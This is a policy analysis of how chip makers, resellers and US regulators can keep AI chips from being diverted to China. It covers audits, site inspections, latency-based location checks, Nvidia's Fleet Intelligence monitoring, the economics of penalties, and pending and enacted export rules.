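The staff recommended that chip makers audit every distributor's export controls annually, using point-of-sale data. Auditors should also screen the distributor's customers and examine evidence of its own checks on them, the staff said. The same audits would work equally well for distributors of AI servers.

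### What has changed since

Analog Devices told the staff that it planned to begin annual audits of all its distributors in its 2025 financial year. AMD planned a separate audit in 2024 to check whether distributors were sending its products to the customers they named. Neither company appears to have published the results, and there seems to have been no comparable public inquiry into AI chip distributors.

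Nvidia has made the most visible changes, focusing on who may buy its chips. In July 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that the company had cut its list of approved customers in Asia by more than half under pressure from Washington, and had tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Firms that lost their approval could reapply after making changes. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia sent out field inspectors and called customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine.

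A shorter list leaves Nvidia with fewer companies to audit. But a firm that has lost its approval can still try to buy from one that has kept it. The list therefore works only if approved customers are banned from reselling and someone checks that they comply.

By November, Nvidia was also requiring cloud companies to join its monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Downing reported that partners also had to meet a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers. At the end of the month, Nvidia said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products were still there.

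There is little sign so far that these steps have stopped grey-market sales. Sellers in China were reportedly offering thousands of B300s in late November (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One seller, GPU Mart, attributed a surge in sales to the new US rule on remote access, and a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. These are sellers' own accounts, and some of the stock may not exist.

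If the rule did increase sales, one possible reason is that some data centres outside China can no longer rent their chips to Chinese customers. An operator with idle servers and a loan to repay has a strong incentive to sell the servers, even if its contract forbids it. Chip makers could make unauthorised sales less tempting by quickly approving legitimate second-hand buyers or offering to buy the servers back.

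### Where audits run into trouble

Small resellers outside the United States are the hardest to audit. A reseller with five employees may have no contract with the chip maker and no American assets, and BIS has little power over it. An audit could also cost more than the reseller earns from selling one or two servers. The chip maker's best option may be to require its distributors to stop supplying resellers that refuse to identify their customers. This works only if the reseller cannot get the same servers elsewhere.

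Commercial secrecy is another problem, because a distributor's customer list is one of its most valuable assets and a chip maker that sees it could approach those customers directly. Companies are also secretive about the audits themselves. The Senate staff did not publish the exact frequency of AMD's and Analog Devices' audits because they accepted that it was commercially sensitive. An independent auditor can help, as with cloud companies' customer lists, but the chip maker and distributor have to agree on who chooses and pays the auditor.

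The SIA also complains that some jurisdictions treat routine due diligence as espionage. It does not name them, but China is the obvious example. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and detained five of its local employees. A broader anti-espionage law took effect that July. An auditor counting servers in Singapore does not face this risk, but if some are missing and a dealer in Shenzhen is advertising the same model, a local investigator who visits the dealer to read the serial numbers could be arrested.

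## How can a seller know where chips are after delivery?

An audit can show which customer received a server, but the customer can move it afterward. To check whether it is still there, a seller can send an inspector or have the chips report over the internet. Chip companies already do inspections. Remote reporting is newer, and Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some customers to use it.

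### What an inspector should check

NVIDIA said that it would keep visiting customers' sites, but it did not say how many visits it would make, how much notice it would give, or what the inspectors do. The smuggling cases suggest that inspectors need to establish that the machines are the ones the seller shipped, that they work, and that they stay at the site.

An inspector can identify servers by their serial numbers, but the number on a server's case is weak evidence. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly moved serial numbers from real servers onto replicas. Software can also read a serial number from each Nvidia data-centre chip in a running server, and the inspector can compare these numbers with the shipping records. At a site with 300 eight-chip servers, collecting all 2,400 numbers takes minutes. The inspector should run the software personally, because a customer can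 edit a printed list.

To confirm that the servers run, the inspector can ask the operator to run them all at full load and then read the power meter for the buyer's racks. The meter should show about 3 MW for 300 of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers. If it shows 1 MW, about 200 servers are missing or not running at full load.

It is harder to establish whether the servers stay, because an inspection shows only where they are that day. If the customer knows that the next visit is a year away, it can ship the servers out the next day and have almost twelve months before anyone notices. Something like this reportedly happened in the $120 million deal for 2,400 H100s. A single announced visit may help a smuggler, who can cite it as evidence of compliance when ordering more.

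The seller therefore needs to return on dates the customer can't predict, and the sales contract has to give it the right to do so. The visits can rarely be a complete surprise, because the buyer has to register the inspectors with the data centre in advance. But a day's notice is probably short enough. At about 130 kg each, 300 DGX H100s weigh 39 tonnes, and a smuggler who has sent them to Shenzhen can't bring them back overnight. A day might be enough to set up replicas, so the inspector still has to read the chips' serial numbers and check the power.

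Repeated visits add very little to the cost of a large order, but four a year at $10,000 each would add 16 percent to the cost of a single $250,000 server. Sellers need something cheaper for small customers and for the months between visits. The data centre operator could report the monthly power use of the buyer's racks, which would fall if someone removed the servers. The seller could also check the chips' location remotely.

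### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A seller can use this limit by having a server in a known place send a message to the chip and time the reply. The signal has to go there and back, so:

distance in km ≤ 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

If the reply takes 5 ms, the chip is at most 500 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and every piece of equipment along the route adds delay. These delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so the formula gives a maximum distance.

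Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal through fibre needs at least 20 ms for the round trip, so a chip that answers a Singapore server faster than that can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A cautious seller would set the limit somewhat lower, since these figures are rounded and radio or laser links through air and space are faster than fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would take about 13 ms.

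| Reply time at a Singapore server | Greatest possible distance | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore. It could be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, but not in Kuala Lumpur. |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in mainland China. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in southern China, in Bangkok, or in Johor on a slow connection. |

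A fast answer can therefore rule out China, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip is there. If an honest customer's chips in Bangkok keep taking 30 ms to answer, the seller needs a timing server closer to Bangkok. Using several servers can also narrow down the location, since each response time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

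The method is hardest to use near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a server in Hanoi could rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip replied in little more than 1 ms.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill that would mandate location checks, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To get within 20 miles, the seller must account for all but about 0.3 ms of the delay. Either figure is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to detect a server's move to another data centre in the same city. Such a move can be the first step in a diversion, and only a visit or a check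 with the data centre would catch it.

### How attestation ties the answer to one chip

Timing shows that some device answered from within a certain distance, but not which device. Cryptographic attestation can identify the chip. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. A location check that uses attestation works like this:

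1. The timing server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer, and the signature shows which chip replied. The server has to time the same message whose signature it checks, because two separate messages could come from different devices.

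Signing also takes time. If it takes 5 ms and the seller can't reliably subtract this, the chip's greatest possible distance from the timing server grows by 500 km. The check relies on the private key staying secret and on the timing servers being where the seller thinks they are.

Nvidia's chips already support attestation, but its purpose is to show that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A customer that processes medical records, for example, may want this proof about a rented chip. As Nvidia explained in May 2026, the chip measures its own state and signs the measurements, and Nvidia's attestation service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Intel describes a similar arrangement for servers that combine its processors with Nvidia's chips, in which the evidence about the Nvidia chip also goes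 to Nvidia's service. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its configuration intact, but it shows where the chip is only if the seller also times the reply.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's system for monitoring chips after delivery is called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends data to a service Nvidia runs. The system's everyday purpose is maintenance, such as finding chips that overheat or sit idle.

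NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects:

- **Identity:** each chip's serial number and unique identifier, along with identifiers for the server and its network hardware
- **Network:** the server's private and public internet addresses
- **Configuration:** versions of the operating system, drivers and firmware, and when the server last started
- **Activity:** how busy each chip is, and its power use, temperature, memory use and errors

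The serial numbers are probably the most useful item for preventing diversion, because Nvidia can compare them with its shipping records. The public internet address shows only roughly where the chips are, because it is assigned to a network connection rather than a building.

How Fleet Intelligence locates a chip is less clear. In December 2025 a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited an Nvidia official who said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official compared the result to what other internet-based services can provide. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions delay. Nvidia's list of the data it collects includes no delay measurement, but Nvidia could time the connections at its own end without the agent recording anything.

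The customer also supplies a location. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", which group machines by data centre, state or country. Customers originally assigned machines to zones on a dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory* page, the agent has supplied the zone label since version 1.4.2, but the customer still chooses it when enrolling the machine. The release notes for version 1.9, in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation, also mention a "location" field. A location taken from a timed and signed reply would be much stronger evidence than one that repeats the customer's label, which is no better than the installation address on an end-use certificate. A regulator should ask NVIDIA which of these the field contains before relying on a report.

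The strength of the evidence also depends on the chip's generation:

| Generation | Examples | Can the agent monitor it? | Does Fleet Intelligence support attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's successor to Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell | B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | A100 | Yes, in the current documentation | No |

Nvidia runs the attestation check daily or on demand. For Hopper and older chips, it receives a serial number but no signed proof that the report came from the chip with that number.

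Even so, Nvidia would have known much more about Megaspeed, where about 50,000 chips were unaccounted for, if every server had run the agent from the start. It could have listed the serial number of each missing chip and the date it last reported. Most of the 50,000 were apparently Blackwells, which support attestation. Chips in storage are switched off and can't report, so an inspector would still have had to visit the warehouse.

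### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia was initially wary of anything that looked like tracking. In August 2025, responding to calls for remote off switches in exported chips, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", said that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, and did not mention smuggling. The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

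On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. This went beyond its reported condition for official partners in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg described the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*).

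Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia did not say where the chips were. Many may be in places where smuggling is unlikely, since one early user was Lambda, an American cloud company. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also gave no start date and did not specify which generations of chips the requirement covers.

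The requirement applies only to neoclouds. Nvidia's statement does not mention companies that buy servers for their own use, as Company-1 claimed to do in the Super Micro case, or distributors with servers in stock. To cover the known smuggling routes, a seller would need to include both, but someone would have to count the servers still in their boxes because those can't run an agent.

### What happens if a customer stops reporting?

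Nvidia's statement does not specify any consequence for a customer that refuses to install the agent or later stops reporting. Nvidia's *Usage* page explains how customers can remove a machine from the service, after which it sends nothing until they enrol it again. A customer may do this for ordinary reasons, such as retiring a server.

Nvidia can probably tell when a machine stops reporting, since the version 1.2 release notes in its *Fleet Intelligence* documentation mention an "Agent Connectivity" alert. But according to the user guide, customers set up alerts for themselves and can mute them. For Nvidia to use the alert against smuggling, its own staff would also need to see it and have instructions to act on it.

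A server going silent is weak evidence that it has been moved. If a neocloud has 1,000 servers and repairs or network faults take 1 percent offline on any given day, ten silent servers are normal. If 300 go silent in the same week, the seller could reasonably require the neocloud to explain why within a few days, send an inspector if the servers aren't back online within two weeks, and stop further deliveries until someone has found them.

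The threat of losing future deliveries is the strongest part of this procedure, because Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip. But like resale bans, the threat works much better on an established neocloud than on a company set up for a single order.

### Security and Chinese suspicion

Nvidia objected to kill switches and backdoors because hackers could find and exploit them. This is a good argument against building a secret shutdown mechanism into a chip, but it applies much less to location reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that software for location checks would be visible to the chip's owner, could not read the customer's data, and would leave the chip running normally even if it moved. Fleet Intelligence's agent is similar. According to NVIDIA (2026), it only reads data and does not modify the system, and its source code is public.

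Any program that runs on every server and sends data to an outside company still gives attackers one more target. Customers can inspect the agent's code, but they have to trust Nvidia to protect the data that reaches its service.

China's top cybersecurity regulator has called Nvidia in to ask whether its chips contain backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security. Reuters linked the questioning to American calls for location verification. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening security. This may not reassure Chinese buyers, who have political as well as technical reasons to be suspicious.

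This matters less for chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell in China. But the United States now permits some H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and Nvidia's wording, "non-US Neocloud providers", doesn't exclude Chinese ones. If the requirement covers Chinese providers, some may prefer to buy from a Chinese chip maker.

### Privacy

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location is far less sensitive than data that chip companies already gather, such as power use, which can reveal when a customer is training a model. This is a fair defence of a check that reports only location, but a weaker one of Fleet Intelligence, which collects dozens of other measurements for each chip and keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the period. A neocloud might reasonably object to giving its supplier a year's record of how busy its servers are, especially since Nvidia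 has its own cloud business.

Nvidia could meet this objection by offering non-US neoclouds a separate version for compliance. To check for diversion, Nvidia needs a chip's serial number, a signed reply and the time the reply took, but not data on how hard the chip is working.

### Older and disconnected chips

The lack of attestation for Hopper chips is a serious gap, because they were Nvidia's main AI product before Blackwell and feature in several known smuggling cases. Nvidia may be able to narrow the gap. The company told Reuters in December 2025 that it was examining options for earlier generations, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes of location verification exist on the H100. But a software update would help only where the owner installs it. It won't locate chips already in China, because the people who smuggled or bought them have no reason to install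 it.

Some data centres deliberately have no internet connection, often because they handle secret or sensitive work. Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode for these sites, which saves the agent's readings to a file. But nobody can time a reply from an unconnected chip, and the customer handles the file before the seller sees it. Site visits are the better option here. The bill that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports would accept on-site audits in place of remote checks, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips.

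### Is the technology ready?

Trade associations have argued that location verification is untested and that companies should validate it at "global deployment scale" before it is required. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. It adds that Nvidia itself has described software-based location verification as technically feasible.

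Fleet Intelligence has partly settled this dispute by showing that customers can run Nvidia's agent on more than 100,000 chips, but it hasn't shown how often the service gets a chip's location right. Nvidia could find out by testing chips at sites its staff control, in several countries and on fast and slow connections, and publishing how often the reported location was wrong. It should also have outside experts try to deceive the system because, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News, attackers with enough money and skill might be able to fake a chip's location.

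Even an accurate location would not show who is using the chip. A server in Johor can pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet. Fleet Intelligence would show that the chips were in use, but not by whom. A seller has to examine the neocloud's customer records to find that out.

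## Will companies take these steps voluntarily, or must the law require them?

Most checks beyond the legal minimum take time or money, or lose the seller a sale. Whether a company does them voluntarily depends on what it earns from a suspicious order, what it risks by filling it, and whether another buyer wants the same chips. The incentives differ between Nvidia and a reseller with five employees, and they are weaker for checks after delivery than before it.

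### What a suspicious sale is worth

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty for a violation is a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Suppose a seller would make a $10 million profit on a $100 million order. The maximum fine is $200 million. If the seller cares only about money, it will refuse the order only when the expected fine is larger than the profit:

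- chance of the full fine × $200 million > $10 million
- chance of the full fine > 5%

A 5 percent chance of a fine may be hard to reach, because the buyer has to divert the chips, someone has to notice, and BIS has to show that the seller had knowledge and then seek the maximum. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists detect 25 percent of smuggling. If BIS could prove the seller's knowledge in one detected case in ten (an invented figure), the chance of a fine would be 2.5 percent, even for a seller that was certain the chips were going to China. The expected fine would be $5 million, and the sale would still be profitable.

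The chance needed to deter a seller rises with its profit and falls with the size of the fine:

| Profit on a $100 million sale | Chance needed if the fine is $200 million | Chance needed if the fine is $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.5% | 10% |
| $10 million | 5% | 20% |
| $50 million | 25% | 100% |

The bottom row is closest to Nvidia, which kept more than half of its revenue as profit in its 2025 financial year. Server makers and distributors earn much less on each sale, so the same fine deters them more.

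Actual fines have also been well below the maximum. Seagate's $300 million penalty was roughly 27 percent of the value of the hard drives involved, which were worth about $1.1 billion, while the maximum was 200 percent. BIS said at the time that the penalty was more than double Seagate's estimated profit on the sales. If a company expected a fine of twice its profit, the fine alone would deter it only if it thought the chance of being fined was at least 50 percent.

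Other punishments matter more to some sellers. A person who wilfully violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, which should worry an executive far more than a fine that the company pays. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which would put most resellers out of business. BIS seems unlikely to do this to Nvidia because, as Caro points out, the government and nearly every American company building AI depend on its chips.

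### Why refusing costs less when chips are scarce

The calculation above assumes that a seller loses all the profit on an order it refuses. It loses much less when other buyers are waiting. Suppose the seller can sell the same $100 million of servers to another customer at the same price a month later. At an interest rate of 8 percent a year, the delay costs it about $670,000. A 0.34 percent chance of the full fine is then enough to make refusal the better choice. At the 2.5 percent chance in the earlier example, the expected fine is more than seven times the cost of waiting.

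There is good reason to expect some voluntary caution from Nvidia. More than two-thirds of its revenue comes from customers headquartered in the United States, according to Caro, and AI laboratories that have built their software around its chips can't easily switch to a rival's. Nvidia can therefore turn away a questionable Malaysian buyer without much fear of losing business to AMD.

The argument is weaker further down the supply chain. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with 50 servers in stock may have only one interested customer. A salesperson who turns down an order may lose the commission even if a colleague sells the same servers next month. Smugglers can also pay extra. If the suspicious buyer offers 10 percent above the normal price, refusing the $100 million order again costs the seller $10 million.

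The chip shortage may not last. Once chip makers can meet demand, each refused order will be a lost sale, and a company that adopted strict checks during the shortage will be tempted to relax them.

### Does looking harder create liability?

A seller could also reason that asking questions is risky. If a customer gives an odd answer to one of BIS's optional questions, the seller has to investigate, whereas a competitor that didn't ask can say it was unaware of any problem.

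Sellers generally don't reduce their legal risk by avoiding questions before a sale. Wilful avoidance counts as knowledge, so if a seller doesn't ask because it fears the answer, BIS may treat it as having known. An email telling staff not to send a customer the questionnaire would be much more damaging evidence than an incomplete file. Sellers of AI chips usually have a duty to ask anyway, because almost every large buyer fits at least one of BIS's red flags. One of these is an unknown installation address, so a seller that doesn't ask for the address creates a red flag itself.

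Some violations don't depend on what the seller knows. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that licence requirements based on the type of item are "strict liability", as is the ban on unlicensed dealings with companies on the Entity List. Since 19 November 2026, most shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries BIS added have needed a licence, so a seller that ships without a required licence breaks the law however little it knows about the buyer.

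Good checks can also reduce a penalty. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, a supplement to the EAR, an effective compliance programme counts in a company's favour. If the company reports a violation itself, the starting point for the penalty in a serious case is half the legal maximum instead of the full amount, or $100 million instead of $200 million in the example. At a 2.5 percent chance of being caught, that $100 million reduction is worth $2.5 million on average, enough to pay for 250 site visits at $10,000 each.

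The discount is less effective at persuading a company to report, because reporting guarantees that BIS will find out. A seller that cared only about money would prefer a 2.5 percent chance of a $200 million fine to a certain fine of even $10 million. But BIS has closed most voluntary disclosures with a warning letter or no action, which makes reporting more attractive than it would seem from the maximum fines alone. Since 2023, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty.

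The worry about liability is more reasonable for checks after delivery, which no general rule requires. General Prohibition 10 forbids a seller to service chips once it knows they have been diverted. If an inspector finds that 50 of a customer's 300 servers have gone to China, the seller can no longer repair those 50 and may have to stop supplying the customer. Without the inspection, it could have kept earning money from the repairs and from sales to the customer.

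BIS could reduce this problem by promising not to penalise a seller for the original sale if the seller discovers diversion through its own checks and reports it within, say, 30 days. The promise should exclude sellers that knew about the diversion when they shipped. BIS would give up little, because it has a weak case against an honest seller.

A company also has to show that it took its checks seriously. Morgan Lewis warns that standard contract clauses and self-certifications cannot by themselves outweigh other signs of a violation. It recommends a written "high probability" protocol, a fixed set of criteria that staff apply to every doubtful transaction. The advice is for data centres, but it would suit sellers equally well. A seller with a record of these checks can defend a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong.

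### What public pressure got from Nvidia

Nvidia is the best test of how much a company will change under pressure when the law does not require it to. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had created two posts, a Chief Compliance Officer and a Vice President of Global Intelligence, to help lead its export control team (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said the board had set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and that he was having the Chief Security Officer report directly to him.

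Nvidia added the compliance chief just before Huang faced Congress, and at about the same time made its monitoring software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia made these substantial changes without waiting for a law, but they came late, more than a year after Senator Cotton called for an investigation of Megaspeed. The company had cut its list of approved Asian customers in the summer of 2026, but the new posts and the board committee became public only after Huang's relationship with a former head of Megaspeed became a scandal and the government confirmed a criminal investigation.

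Regulators can't rely on scandals to make companies further improve their due diligence, and political pressure can ease quickly. On 6 December, three days after Huang's testimony, Attorney General Todd Blanche called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen" and said the Justice Department had no evidence that the company was violating the law, according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026).

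It is too early to say whether the new posts will stop any diversion. Much depends on whether the compliance chief can block a sale that the sales team wants, and whether the board committee looks at individual large orders or only at summaries from management. Super Micro had a compliance team, but one of the company's directors allegedly got around the team's hold on Megaspeed.

Pressure also works best on famous companies. Senators can summon the head of Nvidia, and newspapers will report the hearing. Few people have heard of the distributors and resellers that later handle the servers, and a small company that loses its reputation can start again under another name.

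### Where the legal requirements stand

The United States already has several ways to make companies do more due diligence, and Congress may soon add another. These methods differ in which companies must do the work.

| Legal route | Who has to do something | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 rule | An exporter that wants a licence to sell to China | In force since 15 January 2026 |
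| Foundry due diligence rule | Companies that make and package chips for others | In force since January 2025; BIS tightened it in November 2026 |
| Validated end-user status | A data centre operator that wants easier access to chips | Data-centre version created in 2024; the two versions created in 2025 have probably gone |
| Remote access rule | Exporters and anyone who later transfers the chips | In force since 19 November 2026; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
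| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department, and then exporters | Not yet law; part of a defence bill awaiting final votes |

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

BIS sets out the conditions for the H200 and similar chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. Now it considers an application case by case if the exporter does the following:

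1. It shows that the chip is below two limits, a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.
2. It shows that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for their chips. The computing power it sends to China in a given product can't exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States.
3. It confirms that the chips are not for military use and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them.
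4. It obtains a description of the buyer's own KYC procedures and gives it to BIS, along with a list of intended cloud customers in China, Russia and six other places.
5. It describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
6. It has an independent American laboratory test the chips in the United States before they leave. The laboratory can test a sample from each shipment, but it must choose the sample itself.

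The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any company involved in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. This makes the test the most reliable of the conditions, but it can only confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said, and it provides no information about the buyer.

The KYC condition depends on much weaker evidence. The Chinese buyer describes how it screens its customers, and the exporter passes the description on. The rule does not require an independent auditor to visit the buyer or test the procedures, although BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

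BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, which would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate probably covers filling in the form rather than investigating the buyer. Even so, 17 minutes is very little time for an application that can cover thousands of chips.

The rule also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

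### A presumption that chip factories must overcome

In late 2024, it emerged that TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), had made chips for the Chinese design company Sophgo, and that these chips matched a component in one of Huawei's AI processors. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so it could not have ordered them openly.

BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have a recognised reason to think otherwise. One such reason is that the designer is on BIS's list of approved companies or qualifies as an authorised designer. Another is that the foundry or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors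 (an H100 has 80 billion). Foundries must also collect KYC information from authorised designers and report it to BIS.

In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster explains that the remaining options depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

The presumption requires a foundry that has no evidence about a chip to treat it as controlled, whereas a server seller that sees no red flags can ship. BIS could apply the same idea to servers by presuming that a large order is bound for China until the seller has confirmed the end user with an independent source. This would remove most of the incentive not to ask who the end user is. It would also delay legitimate orders, so BIS would need to specify what evidence is enough and exempt established customers adding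 servers at a known site.

### Approving the data centre first

Under the validated end-user programme, the buyer applies to the US government, describes its business and security, and agrees to let American officials visit. If the government approves, sellers can ship eligible goods to the buyer without applying for a licence each time. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the programme to data centres.

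The Biden-era worldwide rule then split the data-centre programme into two types of authorisation. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, companies from the United States and certain partner countries could apply for a Universal authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. Companies from elsewhere could apply for a National authorisation.

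BIS formally removed most of the worldwide rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster names two parts that BIS kept: an exception for chip manufacturing and the wide reach of the controls over foreign-made chips. The Universal and National authorisations are not among them, so BIS probably removed those too. It is now somewhat unclear how a data centre should apply. BIS could clarify this with a short notice.

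The programme gives regular buyers a reason to be open. A neocloud that expects to order chips every few months gains a lot from one thorough review that replaces many smaller ones, while a company set up to smuggle a single shipment would gain very little from inviting American inspectors.

### The remote access rule

BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule only partly reverses that position. It requires a licence to supply chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

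The rule also covers changes made after export. If a neocloud buys chips for local customers and then transfers them to serve Chinese customers above the limit, the transfer can need a licence even if the company making it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

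Because this part of the rule depends on what a seller knows, sellers could still be tempted to ask few questions about a neocloud's customers. The separate licence requirement for the five added countries gives them much less opportunity to do this.

The rule is "interim final", meaning that it took effect before BIS had collected public comments, so its details may change. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The government had been considering the problem for much longer, and in January the House voted 369 to 22 for a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act,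 that would explicitly give BIS power over remote access (Morrison Foerster).

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would be the first US law to require checks on AI chips after delivery. The original text (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The bill's requirements have since become more flexible.

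The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted four kinds of mechanism: periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, periodic certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, location checks based on signal delay, and other methods the Commerce Department approves. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 kept this approach and gave the department up to a year. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether chips have gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

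This flexibility helps data centres that have no internet connection and owners of older chips that can't sign a reply, but it could also let a weak check satisfy the law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a buyer could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the $120 million deal, in which the buyer reportedly moved the chips after Nvidia's inspection, supports the point. The Commerce Department could fix this without a new vote in Congress by adding short-notice visits to its regulations.

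The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version of the bill would require about $12 million of federal spending from 2026 to 2031. That is about the price of eight racks of B300 chips, at the $1.5 million per rack assumed in the earlier resale example.

Industry's main objection is that the technology is unproven. In March 2026 the SIA, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond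 to requests for comment. But its decision two weeks later to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers fits his account better than the SIA's. Even if a company can do something, it may prefer not to be legally required to do it, since a legal duty brings deadlines and penalties.

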